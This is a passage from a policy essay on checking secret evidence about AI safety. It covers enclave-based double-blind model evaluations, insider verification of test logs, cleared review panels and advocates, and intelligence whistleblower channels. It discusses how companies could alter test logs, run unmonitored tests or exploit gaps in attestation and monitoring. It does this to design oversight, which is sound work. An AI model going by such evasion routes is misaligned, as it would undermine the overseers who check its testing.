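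They also point out that running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves prevents any single manufacturer from faking the result unnoticed, but means that one broken enclave could leak the secrets. A company accused of altering results might reasonably accept three enclaves for a harmless log but only one for a log containing weapons advice.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's answers.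 The technical report puts the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA, the chip's manufacturer. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

Both sides may want to hide parts of their software as well as their data, which makes step 4 of the comparison harder. The design allows hidden code if it uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In practice, Google's model relied on too much proprietary code for the project to rewrite, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

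These gaps are tolerable in a cooperative safety test. They would matter much more if Google were accused of altering a log, because Google would be vouching for the machine that checked the accusation. That kind of dispute would require at least an independent attestation service.

The public also learned very little about Gemini from the trial. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The technology can control who learns a result, but the parties still decide who that will be. In the altered-log case, the regulator should insist before the comparison runs that the result be published either way. Otherwise the company could publish the result only if it was a "match".

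Standards might shorten negotiations. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards. A regulator could also write one comparison program and use it for every company, so that lawyers and engineers wouldn't have to review a new one in each dispute.

### Why the checks still need insiders

The closest study of how technical checks and whistleblowers can support each other comes from research on international AI agreements. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to check on each other without stealing each other's models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three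 rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

One of their suggestions deals with a log that was false from the start. A company loads its declarations, such as its training code, onto a computer. The verifier takes only a hash of them, to confirm that the company has made the same declarations elsewhere. An employee then reads the parts about her own work and checks whether they are true, while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The engineer could read the log of 3 March in this way and tell the regulator whether it records what she saw, without taking a copy or describing the weapons advice.

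Insiders are also the best hope of finding tests that nobody logged, because someone who ran such a test would know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a company's total declared computing with power readings from its data centres. That might expose months of secret training on thousands of chips, but a test with 400 questions would use far too little power to show up.

The technical checks help insiders in return. The engineer only has to say which file to check, without handing over the log or persuading anyone that she is honest. The comparison also takes so little work that the regulator could run it on every test from the past quarter, which would give her the cover of a routine inspection.

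Companies benefit too, since a reliable comparison can clear them of a false accusation. This protection matters if a government pays whistleblowers, as Baker and colleagues suggest it might, because rewards could tempt people to invent violations. They propose paying only when somebody can independently confirm the allegation.

Cheating a technical check usually takes several people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Those totals overstate a cheat's risk of exposure, since two or three people could alter a test log. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear" because a determined violator could confine the secret to a small, loyal group. They also say that many of the technical tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested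 against serious attempts to defeat them, so for now a verifier would have to rely more on people.

That may become harder as AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, overseers and data-centre staff even if AI replaces the engineers. But a technician who replaces faulty chips is unlikely to know that a model gave dangerous answers to 31 questions and that the release committee heard about only three.

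## Review panels and advocates cleared to see secret evidence

A technical check can show whether somebody altered a test log, but people have to judge whether the tests in it were safe enough to run. If the evidence has to stay secret, they need permission to see it. A cleared panel is a group that has this permission and gives an opinion on the evidence. Governments use such panels to review intelligence work, and drug companies use similar groups to monitor ongoing trials. OpenAI and Anthropic can stop inviting private evaluators, but a law can give a panel access that they can't withdraw.

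### How a panel works and where bias gets in

A panel's work has six steps, and each can tilt the result without anybody telling a lie.

| Step | What happens | How it can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A minister, court or board picks the members | They may pick people who already agree with them |
| Vetting | Officials check each candidate's background | Critics may fail more often, or never apply |
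| Access | The holder of the secrets hands over records | The panel may see mostly the records that help the holder |
| Questioning | Members question witnesses in private | Nobody present may know enough to contradict a witness |
| Decision | Members vote or agree on a text | Pressure to agree can hide doubts |
| Public summary | The panel and the holder settle what to publish | Reassuring findings may be easier to clear than alarming ones |

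Even a modest bias in vetting can change a panel's majority view. Suppose half of all qualified experts think a company's testing is dangerous. A panel of five picked at random would have a worried majority half the time. If worried experts are only half as likely as others to pass vetting, perhaps because more of them have worked for campaign groups, they make up a third of the cleared candidates. The chance of a worried majority then falls to 21%, even if every official followed the rules.

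A panel can't easily tell when it has been given a biased selection of documents, because members can only ask for ones they suspect exist. It helps if the review includes someone whose job is to argue against the people who hold the secrets.

### Britain's special advocates

Britain has the most developed system for letting cleared advocates see secret evidence. The government can ask a court for a closed hearing, which the other party and their own lawyers can't attend. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, represents the excluded party's interests. Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, lists this procedure alongside an older one, public interest immunity, under which the court bars both sides from using the secret evidence. In a closed hearing, the government can win with evidence its opponent never sees. Parliament introduced the system for deportation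 cases in 1997, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to civil claims generally.

The advocate first meets the excluded person and hears their side. According to the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), an advocate who has then read the secret material can press for more documents, argue that the government could safely disclose a summary, and test the evidence before the judge. But the advocate can no longer take instructions, and needs the court's permission to communicate with the person at all.

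The ban sensibly prevents advocates from revealing secret evidence through their questions. If an advocate who has read an intelligence report asks a suspect where he was on 4 May, the suspect learns that somebody was watching that day. But the ban also stops the advocate from finding out what the suspect could say in his defence. He might, for example, have a hospital record showing that he was somewhere else. Advocates can ask the judge for permission to put a question, but they seldom do because the government normally learns of the request and can object.

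The same thing could happen to the engineer who reports unmonitored tests. Suppose the company tells a panel in secret that a second monitor covered every run she named. She may know that this monitor was broken all week, but an advocate who has heard the company's answer can't ask her about it. Her advocate should therefore ask her beforehand about every excuse the company might offer.

The advocate shouldn't also decide the case, because someone who expects to decide it has less reason to press a weak argument that might turn out to be right. In evidence to Parliament, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2013) argued that the advocate's job was to bring out what seemed wrong in the minister's case, and that advocates could do this most reliably in "a real case in front of a real judge".

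### The demand for a gist

An advocate can't do much for someone who doesn't know what the accusation is. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. Some knew that the allegations against them included buying particular equipment and meeting named suspects at stated times and places. The court held that they could answer these allegations, even though much of the evidence was secret. It found the procedure unfair to others, who knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists but not what linked the money to terrorism.

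A few months later, Britain's highest court applied this reasoning to control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. The House of Lords' judgment in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) concerned three men. The trial judge for one of them, known as AF, had found that the essence of the case against him was secret. According to a law report in The Times, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the court ruled that a suspect under a control order must get enough information to give their advocate effective instructions. This information is usually called a gist, a summary specific enough for the suspect to answer but without the protected detail.

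The judges also refused to make an exception for secret evidence that seems impossible to rebut. A judge who has heard only one side can't easily tell whether the other side could rebut it.

The rule has force because, if a judge decides that fairness requires disclosure and the government still keeps the material secret, it may have to argue its case without it. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, had observed in an earlier case that authorities under such pressure tend to find they can disclose more than they first thought. Sometimes they prefer to lose, and the government later revoked AF's control order instead of telling him more.

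The gist "the company had other safeguards" would be too vague for the engineer to answer. If the gist were "The company says a second monitor covered all the runs you named", she could reply that the monitor was broken, and the gist would not reveal how the monitor works or what would evade it. People accused of leaking need a gist too. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. This resembles what Lord Bingham, in the earlier case, called "a bare, unsubstantiated assertion which he could do no more than deny".

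### The advocates' complaints

Many special advocates are unhappy with the system they work in. In 2021, 33 of them made a joint submission to an official review, and one of them introduced it in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Advocates have long objected to the ban on communication. They have also complained that the government discloses material late and keeps too much of it closed, that they can't easily call their own expert witnesses, and that their support office is too small.

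The advocates also responded to the government's own submission. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) noted that this submission remained unpublished, so the public could read the advocates' reply but not the arguments it answered.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, conducted the review. He knew the subject well, but he had also been the first judge to hear AF's case, and had found that the special advocates gave AF sufficient protection. Someone who has run closed hearings for years may be well placed to spot their practical faults but unlikely to conclude that they are unfair in principle. Ouseley recommended practical improvements, including better support for the advocates, and did not call for an end to closed hearings.

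Both the review and the government's response came late. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, the review covered the five years to June 2018, but Ouseley started work only in February 2021. He finished that December, and the review was published about a year later. In November 2023 Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate in the AF litigation, complained that the government had still not responded. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers (2023) agreed that he had revealed "a sorry state of affairs", even though the Conservatives were then in government. When the government did respond, a minister thanked Ouseley and said that closed hearings properly balanced fair and open justice against national security.

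There is also evidence that access can favour the government's side. While Parliament was considering the 2013 law, a House of Lords paper criticised the Home Secretary for refusing to show some special advocates material that she had shown to the Independent Reviewer. The advocates would have been the most likely to find flaws in the material.

### A board that tested officials' claims of success

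Officials can also base public claims of success on secret evidence. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of almost every phone call Americans made. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by citing 54 counter-terrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency, could test this because its members can read classified files, as can inspectors general and congressional committees. At most three of the board's five members can belong to one party. In a public report in January 2014, the board said it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

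The board reached this conclusion by asking what would have happened without the records. In a plot against the New York subway, for example, the records had supplied one conspirator's phone number, but the FBI already knew about him. The board found one case in seven years where the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. It thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020, after reading the classified record of the taxi driver's case, a federal appeals court also concluded that the phone records had mattered less than officials' public statements might suggest.

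Three members of the board wanted to end the programme, and two dissented. Rachel Brand, one of the dissenters, argued that a programme can be worth keeping even if it has not yet stopped an attack. The board published both opinions, so readers could see that its members disagreed mainly about how to value the programme and interpret the law, and much less about what the secret files contained.

The board was easy to disable because it needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the three members Democrats had selected, leaving one member, who could not start investigations or issue reports in the board's name. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals unlawful, but in July an appeals court suspended his order while the government appealed. The dispute arose partly because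 the law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly say that the president needs a reason to remove them.

Explicit protection from removal might not have helped them. That same May, the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two other agencies out of office during litigation, even though their statutes required a reason for removal. A panel that has to check the government as well as AI companies may therefore be safer outside the executive branch, with several bodies each appointing some of its members.

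### Committees that watch clinical trials

Medicine has a civilian version of these panels that publishes much less. Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is running. The company and the doctors treating patients usually don't see them, because early results could change whom they recruit and how they treat patients. An independent statistician prepares the figures, and the committee discusses them in a closed session, then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop.

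In December 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 who were not taking it. Pfizer, whose chief executive had been promoting the drug to investors two days earlier, stopped the trial at once.

A recommendation to continue reveals much less. The drug may be working, failing or doing slight harm, as long as the results haven't crossed a threshold the committee set in advance. The threshold has to be strict because the committee checks the results repeatedly. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks five times, stopping at any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it will wrongly stop about 14% of such trials. An AI panel that reviews monitoring records every month would have a similar problem, and should decide beforehand how many missed incidents would lead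 it to recommend a halt.

A committee also needs someone outside the company to tell if the company misuses the committee's silence. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's committee, which had seen newer data, wrote to the company and to US health agencies that the figure looked outdated and that 69–74% was more likely. One agency made the concern public overnight, and within days the company published a revised figure of 76%. If the committee could have written only to AstraZeneca, the public might not have learned of its concern.

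Committees that monitor clinical trials work well partly because they see results the drug company doesn't. An AI company normally sees its own test results first and can choose which to pass on. To copy the medical arrangement, it would have to send monitoring records automatically to an independent analyst before its managers interpreted them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

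In a joint statement released by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods because the details were too dangerous to publish. The case shows how much outsiders can learn when officials confirm a claim but keep the evidence secret, although it did not involve an insider's allegation.

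The US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

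Whitehouse's confirmation is good evidence that a weakness exists. His agency has technical expertise, and cryptographers can test a mathematical attack much more conclusively than spies can test a defector's story. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't publicly explain how the agency had checked it.

That greatly affects how much the confirmation adds. Suppose someone thought, from the American statement alone, that the weakness was 80% likely to be real. If the British agency would confirm a real weakness 90% of the time but also repeat an American mistake 60% of the time, its confirmation would raise the probability only to 86%. If its mathematicians had instead checked the work themselves and would let a mistake through 3% of the time, its confirmation would raise the probability above 99%.

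The confirmation establishes far less about how serious the weakness is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government have disclosed whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken some assumptions behind them. The American agencies made their assessment "in consultation with" the companies, and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose. Their reassurances are therefore close to one shared opinion, with Whitehouse's view as partial support.

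*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the day the agencies played down any immediate threat, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The two messages are compatible, because adversaries can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but they were hard to reconcile. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes even security experts struggling to work out how bad the problem was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

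Experts guessed at the undisclosed details, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on a widely used kind of elliptic-curve cryptography. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

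A gist is harder to write here than in a court case, because naming a weak algorithm tells attackers where to look. But the NSA's guidance had already given experts a basis for guessing. A panel might at least have stated whether the attack was possible with existing computers, and whether all its members agreed.

Anthropic had just shown that outside review could be more informative. On 16 November it gave some members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) its unrelated results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Two weeks later, when Anthropic published the results, CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment explained that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, which is hopelessly impractical, but that researchers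 would probably improve it. Other experts could check this reasoning against the published mathematics.

CIRG isn't yet a model for a cleared panel. It lists its 21 members by name, which lets readers look for conflicts of interest. But *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) notes that an Anthropic employee announced the group, though he called it independent. It also notes that the group's website didn't explain how it chose incidents, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. These gaps matter little when the mathematics is published, since anyone can find a mistake. If only the group could see the proof, the public would need to know much more about who chose the reviewers and what they were allowed to say.

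### A panel for AI safety claims

An AI panel hearing the engineer's claim would need members who can read test logs and monitoring code themselves. Otherwise, it would have to accept the company's explanation of them. Most people with these skills have ties to an AI company, and excluding them all could leave the panel without expertise. The panel should instead publish members' interests and keep people off cases involving a current employer, funder or close competitor. It would also benefit from a judge or experienced investigator, because technical experts may not be good at questioning witnesses.

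The engineer should have a cleared advocate with technical help and the right to call an expert. Britain bars such advocates from taking instructions once they have seen the secret evidence, which is too strict for most AI cases. A neutral security officer working for the panel could check the advocate's questions for secrets and pass them to the engineer without showing them to the company. If the company refused to let the engineer see an adequate gist of part of its defence, the panel should ignore that part. The company would need an equal chance to answer her, and if her identity were secret, it too would have to work from a gist.

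Members should serve long, fixed, non-renewable terms so that they have no reason to please whoever appointed them. The law should allow their removal only for misconduct or incapacity, as decided by someone outside both the company and the agency concerned. Members should stay on until their successors arrive, because otherwise a government could stop the panel's work by leaving seats empty.

The panel should publish its vote and any dissent, even if it has to redact the evidence behind them. Suppose each of five members is right 70% of the time and they judge independently. A 5–0 finding that the tests were unmonitored would then be about 69 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a 3–2 finding, the ratio would be only 2.3. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart if the panel announced only its finding. In practice, members see the same documents and hear the same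 witnesses, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, but a split vote should still make readers more cautious.

The risk of a leak grows with the size of the panel. If each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 12 people is 11%. Companies could reasonably insist that members read the most dangerous material on site, and that only a few see any part that would help someone build a weapon. But the risk wouldn't justify excluding the advocate, because adding one person raises it by less than a percentage point.

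The panel should set a date or event after which it will release more. For the cryptographic weaknesses, that could be when the most important systems have moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, so full disclosure might have to wait years. A flaw in a company's monitoring could be safe to describe within weeks of being fixed. Once that date or event arrives, release should be automatic unless someone gives the panel a specific reason to extend the secrecy.

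## How intelligence oversight handles classified complaints

Someone with a classified complaint needs a lawful way to get it to people cleared to read it. American intelligence staff have had one since 1998, when Congress created a procedure for complaints about an "urgent concern". The complaint goes to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), to the head of the agency, and then to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. Three complaints since 2019 have tested the procedure. In two of them, the official who had to pass the complaint on either was its subject or worked for its subject.

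### The route to Congress

All three complaints went to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, who works under the Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates the 18 agencies. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*:

1. An employee of an intelligence agency or of one of its contractors reports to the inspector general in writing. If that isn't feasible, the inspector general writes down what the employee says. Since a 2024 amendment, former employees can also complain about things that happened while they had the job.
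2. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible".
3. If it does, the inspector general sends the complaint and that decision to the Director.
4. The Director has seven days to forward both to the committees, with any comments.
5. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can go to the committees directly. They must first give notice to the Director, through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to make contact securely.

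The 14 days used to run from the day the complaint arrived. *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, from the Director's office (ODNI), still describes the old rule. The new rule gives investigators time to collect evidence before the 14 days begin, but an employee who doesn't know that they have to confirm anything could wait indefinitely.

An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, breach of law or other failing in a federal intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. It can also be a lie to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting an urgent concern. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days. Meanwhile, the employee may tell committee members and their staff that the complaint exists and when it was made.

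The inspector general can see records at any level of classification, but the Director can stop an inquiry to protect "vital national security interests" and then has seven days to tell the committees why. Courts can't review what either official does under the urgent-concern procedure. The law also sets no deadline for the Director to give the security instructions in step 5.

It also does not say what happens when the Director is the person accused, so even a complaint about the Director has to go through the Director. A parallel law for individual agencies, 5 U.S.C. § 416, lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return a complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director.

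### What "appears credible" means

An inspector general can't normally investigate a secret programme in 14 days, and the law doesn't ask for that. The decision only settles which route the complaint takes to Congress. It is easy to confuse with two other findings:

| Finding | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Urgent concern | If the allegation were true, would it be serious enough, and of the right kind, for this procedure? |
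| Appears credible | Is there enough reason to believe it to send it on? |
| Substantiated | Does the evidence support it after an investigation? |

Suppose that 20 of every 100 complaints are true, and that an inspector general finds 18 of those credible along with 40 of the 80 false ones. Then 31% of the 58 complaints that pass are true, compared with about 5% of the 42 that fail. Failing a lenient test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it, provided that the inspector general is honest and has seen the relevant evidence. A finding of "could not determine" should leave an outsider's estimate roughly unchanged.

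### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump was using his office to get foreign help in the 2020 election, mainly through a phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, took the full 14 days to find that the complaint appeared credible. He sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, who didn't forward it. In a letter on 9 September, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) told the House committee that the complaint existed and that Maguire believed he wasn't required to send it. Without the letter, the committee might not have known what to ask for.

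The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) supplied the legal argument for withholding the complaint. The department's lawyers reasoned that the president's call wasn't part of an "intelligence activity" under the Director's authority, so the urgent-concern procedure didn't apply. This reading of the statute was arguable, but it meant that lawyers who served under the president decided whether Congress would receive a complaint about him.

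In 2022, Congress gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* lists this among the questions that earlier laws left open. Congress also removed the requirement that the intelligence activity fall under the Director's authority. Someone could still argue that a president's phone call isn't an intelligence activity, but the Justice Department could no longer overrule the inspector general on that point.

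Under political pressure, the White House published its record of the call on 25 September, and the complaint came out the next day. The complainant hadn't heard the call and relied on other officials' accounts. Even so, the record confirmed the complaint's main allegation, that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate his rival Joe Biden and to deal with Trump's personal lawyer and the attorney general about it. One detail may have been wrong, since the State Department denied that an official named in the complaint had listened in.

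The complaint also mentioned that the administration had frozen military aid to Ukraine. The record couldn't show why, so House investigators had to question officials. The House impeached Trump over the affair, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020 (Klepper, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). The acquittal was not a finding that the complaint was false, because a senator could accept the facts and still think they didn't justify removing a president.

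In April 2026, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused Atkinson of "aggressively" promoting the complainant's story and relying on a biased witness. If true, this would be a good reason to distrust his decision that the complaint appeared credible, but it wouldn't change the record of the call, which Trump's White House had made and published.

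### David Grusch's complaint

In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force and civilian intelligence officer, told a House hearing that the US government was hiding a decades-old programme to recover and copy crashed craft of non-human origin. Grusch (2023) said he had filed an urgent-concern complaint after hearing "concerning reports" from current and former officials. His account was therefore largely second-hand, like the Ukraine complaint.

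The report that the inspector general found Grusch's story "credible and urgent" comes from Grusch's own side. In a statement posted as *David Grusch's DOPSR Cleared Statement and IG Complaint*, he says the inspector general reached this view in July 2022. The inspector general's office hasn't published the decision, but many people took the reported finding as official validation of his story.

Compass Rose, the law firm that had filed the complaint, described the finding more narrowly in June 2023. It said the complaint accused officials of wrongly concealing information from Congress, and that the inspector general had found this accusation credible and urgent. It added that the complaint didn't go into the specifics of that information, and that the firm took no position on them. As far as outsiders can tell, the inspector general judged that an allegation of withholding deserved to reach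 Congress, and did not endorse the existence of alien craft.

House members later asked Thomas Monheim, the inspector general at the time, which people and bases were involved in the alleged programmes. His reply took nearly a month and opened with a general account of the urgent-concern channel, according to Post Apocalyptic Media, a website that covered the exchange. Monheim also wrote that his office hadn't conducted any audit, inspection or review of such programmes that would let it answer fully. More than a year after its reported finding, the office had therefore still not investigated the alleged programmes, which were what interested the public.

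AARO, the Pentagon office that studies unidentified objects, published a historical review in March 2024 that found no evidence that the government or private companies had ever reverse-engineered alien technology. Some of the programmes its witnesses named didn't exist, and others were real secret programmes that had nothing to do with aliens. One was a proposal that officials had rejected. AARO attributed the claims largely to "circular reporting", in which a small group of believers repeated the claim to one another.

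AARO is part of a department that Grusch accused, and it published its conclusion without having interviewed him. That conclusion still deserves more weight than the inspector general's, because AARO looked into the programmes themselves, while the inspector general decided only whether to forward a complaint. As with Curveball, readers took a judgment that a report was plausible to mean that it was true.

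### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers, quotes the inspector general's summary of the complaint's two allegations. The first was that somebody had restricted a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". The second was that an agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime, also for political purposes.

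According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the report was about an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to President Trump. Andrew Bakaj, one of the whistleblower's lawyers, says his client alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her. Gabbard denies any wrongdoing.

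Analysts couldn't tell whether the callers were gossiping or spreading misinformation, but the answer wouldn't settle whether Gabbard restricted the report for political reasons. She could have done so even if the call was worthless gossip, and she could have had good reasons to restrict an important report. The agency's distribution records and her instructions at the time would be much better evidence of her motive.

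The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided on 4 June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she couldn't determine whether they appeared credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still couldn't assess the second. The complainant's lawyers say they learned of the 9 June decision only in February 2026, despite the three-day rule.

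Johnson's finding counts against the first allegation. She was a career official who had also held the post under President Biden, so she had no obvious reason to favour Gabbard. But her office has not disclosed what the new evidence was or who supplied it, and if the people accused supplied it, that evidence deserves less weight. Gabbard had also placed an adviser in Johnson's office in May, though there is no public evidence that he influenced the decision.

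News reports sometimes made the finding sound stronger than it was. Newsday, carrying an Associated Press story, reported that two inspectors general had found the first allegation not credible. But it quotes the second, Christopher Fox, as saying that he would probably have found no "urgent concern", which is a judgement about whether the complaint fits the statute. Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before taking over in October 2025, according to ODNI's *Inspector General* page. He nevertheless respected Johnson's decision on urgency and sent the complaint to Congress.

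The complaint did not reach the committees until February 2026, mainly because the procedure gave Gabbard a role. On 6 June the complainant asked to go to the committees directly, which required security instructions from Gabbard. The inspector general's office asked her for them the same day and at least monthly afterwards. The complaint reached the committees 241 days after the complainant's request, whereas one that the inspector general finds credible should reach them within 21 days.

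Fox blamed the delay on the complexity of the classified material, changes of staff and a 43-day government shutdown. Gabbard says she thought the matter had ended in June and learned only in December that she still had to act. Even if her account is right, an accused official was able to hold up a complaint for months by doing nothing. Her lawyers warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material while briefing members of Congress.

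In his letter outlining the complaint, Fox wrote that the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case (Bertrand, 2026). But Gabbard's office released the letter within two days, including its short description of both allegations. Someone could have written the same description in June and sent it to the committees while officials worked out how to handle the rest.

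The two sides also dispute who made the complaint so hard to handle. Gabbard's lawyers say the complainant put highly classified intelligence into the intake form. The complainant's lawyers say the original one-page complaint, from April, contained no such material, and that investigators then asked for the evidence. The inspector general's office should have both versions and could settle the dispute without revealing either.

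### Few readers, most of them partisan

Fox showed the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They had to read it and hand it back without taking notes. Some of their staff could read it too. Without notes, a reader can't easily compare a complaint's exact wording with a document that becomes available months later.

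The copies were heavily redacted. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said this left him unable to judge the complaint's credibility. The committees' Republican chairs, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, had also read a redacted version but agreed that the complaint was not credible. Cotton called it an effort by the president's critics to undermine him.

Outsiders can learn little from the chairs' dismissal. If a politician would dismiss a complaint about his own side whether it was true or false, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. So does an endorsement from an opponent who would have given it regardless. Outsiders would have learned far more if Cotton had called for an investigation or Warner had called the complaint baseless.

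The readers also lacked the most important document. In a 24 February letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), Warner and his House counterpart, Jim Himes, said that Gabbard's office had refused to provide the unredacted intelligence report, citing "executive privilege", which normally protects a president's discussions with senior advisers. They called this unprecedented for such a report and said that the complainant still had no security instructions.

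The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, including whether a complainant's lawyers do. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Mark Zaid, who signed the complainant's letter with Bakaj. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes his court challenge, which alleges political retaliation and had reached an appeals court by March 2026. If a lawyer can't read the complaint, the complainant has to answer the government's account of it largely alone.

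A week before Gabbard left office on 30 June 2026, the House committee examined the inspector general's effectiveness at a closed hearing, so Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026) is public, but the questioning is not. No public finding on the second allegation has followed.

### Senator Wyden's warnings

People cleared to read a classified complaint sometimes believe it but can't publicly explain why. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was in this position on 26 May 2011, when the Senate was about to extend parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, for four years. He warned that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He later explained in *Sen. Ron Wyden on NSA Spying* that Senate rules on classified information had barred him from giving specifics.

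His colleague Mark Udall recalled in 2013 that he had argued in the same debate that section 215, which covers business records, lacked sufficient privacy safeguards (Congressional Record, 2013). A careful listener in 2011 could therefore have known which section mattered and that the official reading of it differed from the public one, but not that it was the basis for the mass collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed two years later.

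The disclosures confirmed the substance of the warning. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what section 215 allowed. It didn't decide whether the collection was constitutional. Rivero (2016) says that the court found it unconstitutional, but he quotes only the court's finding that the government's interpretation was "irreconcilable" with the statute.

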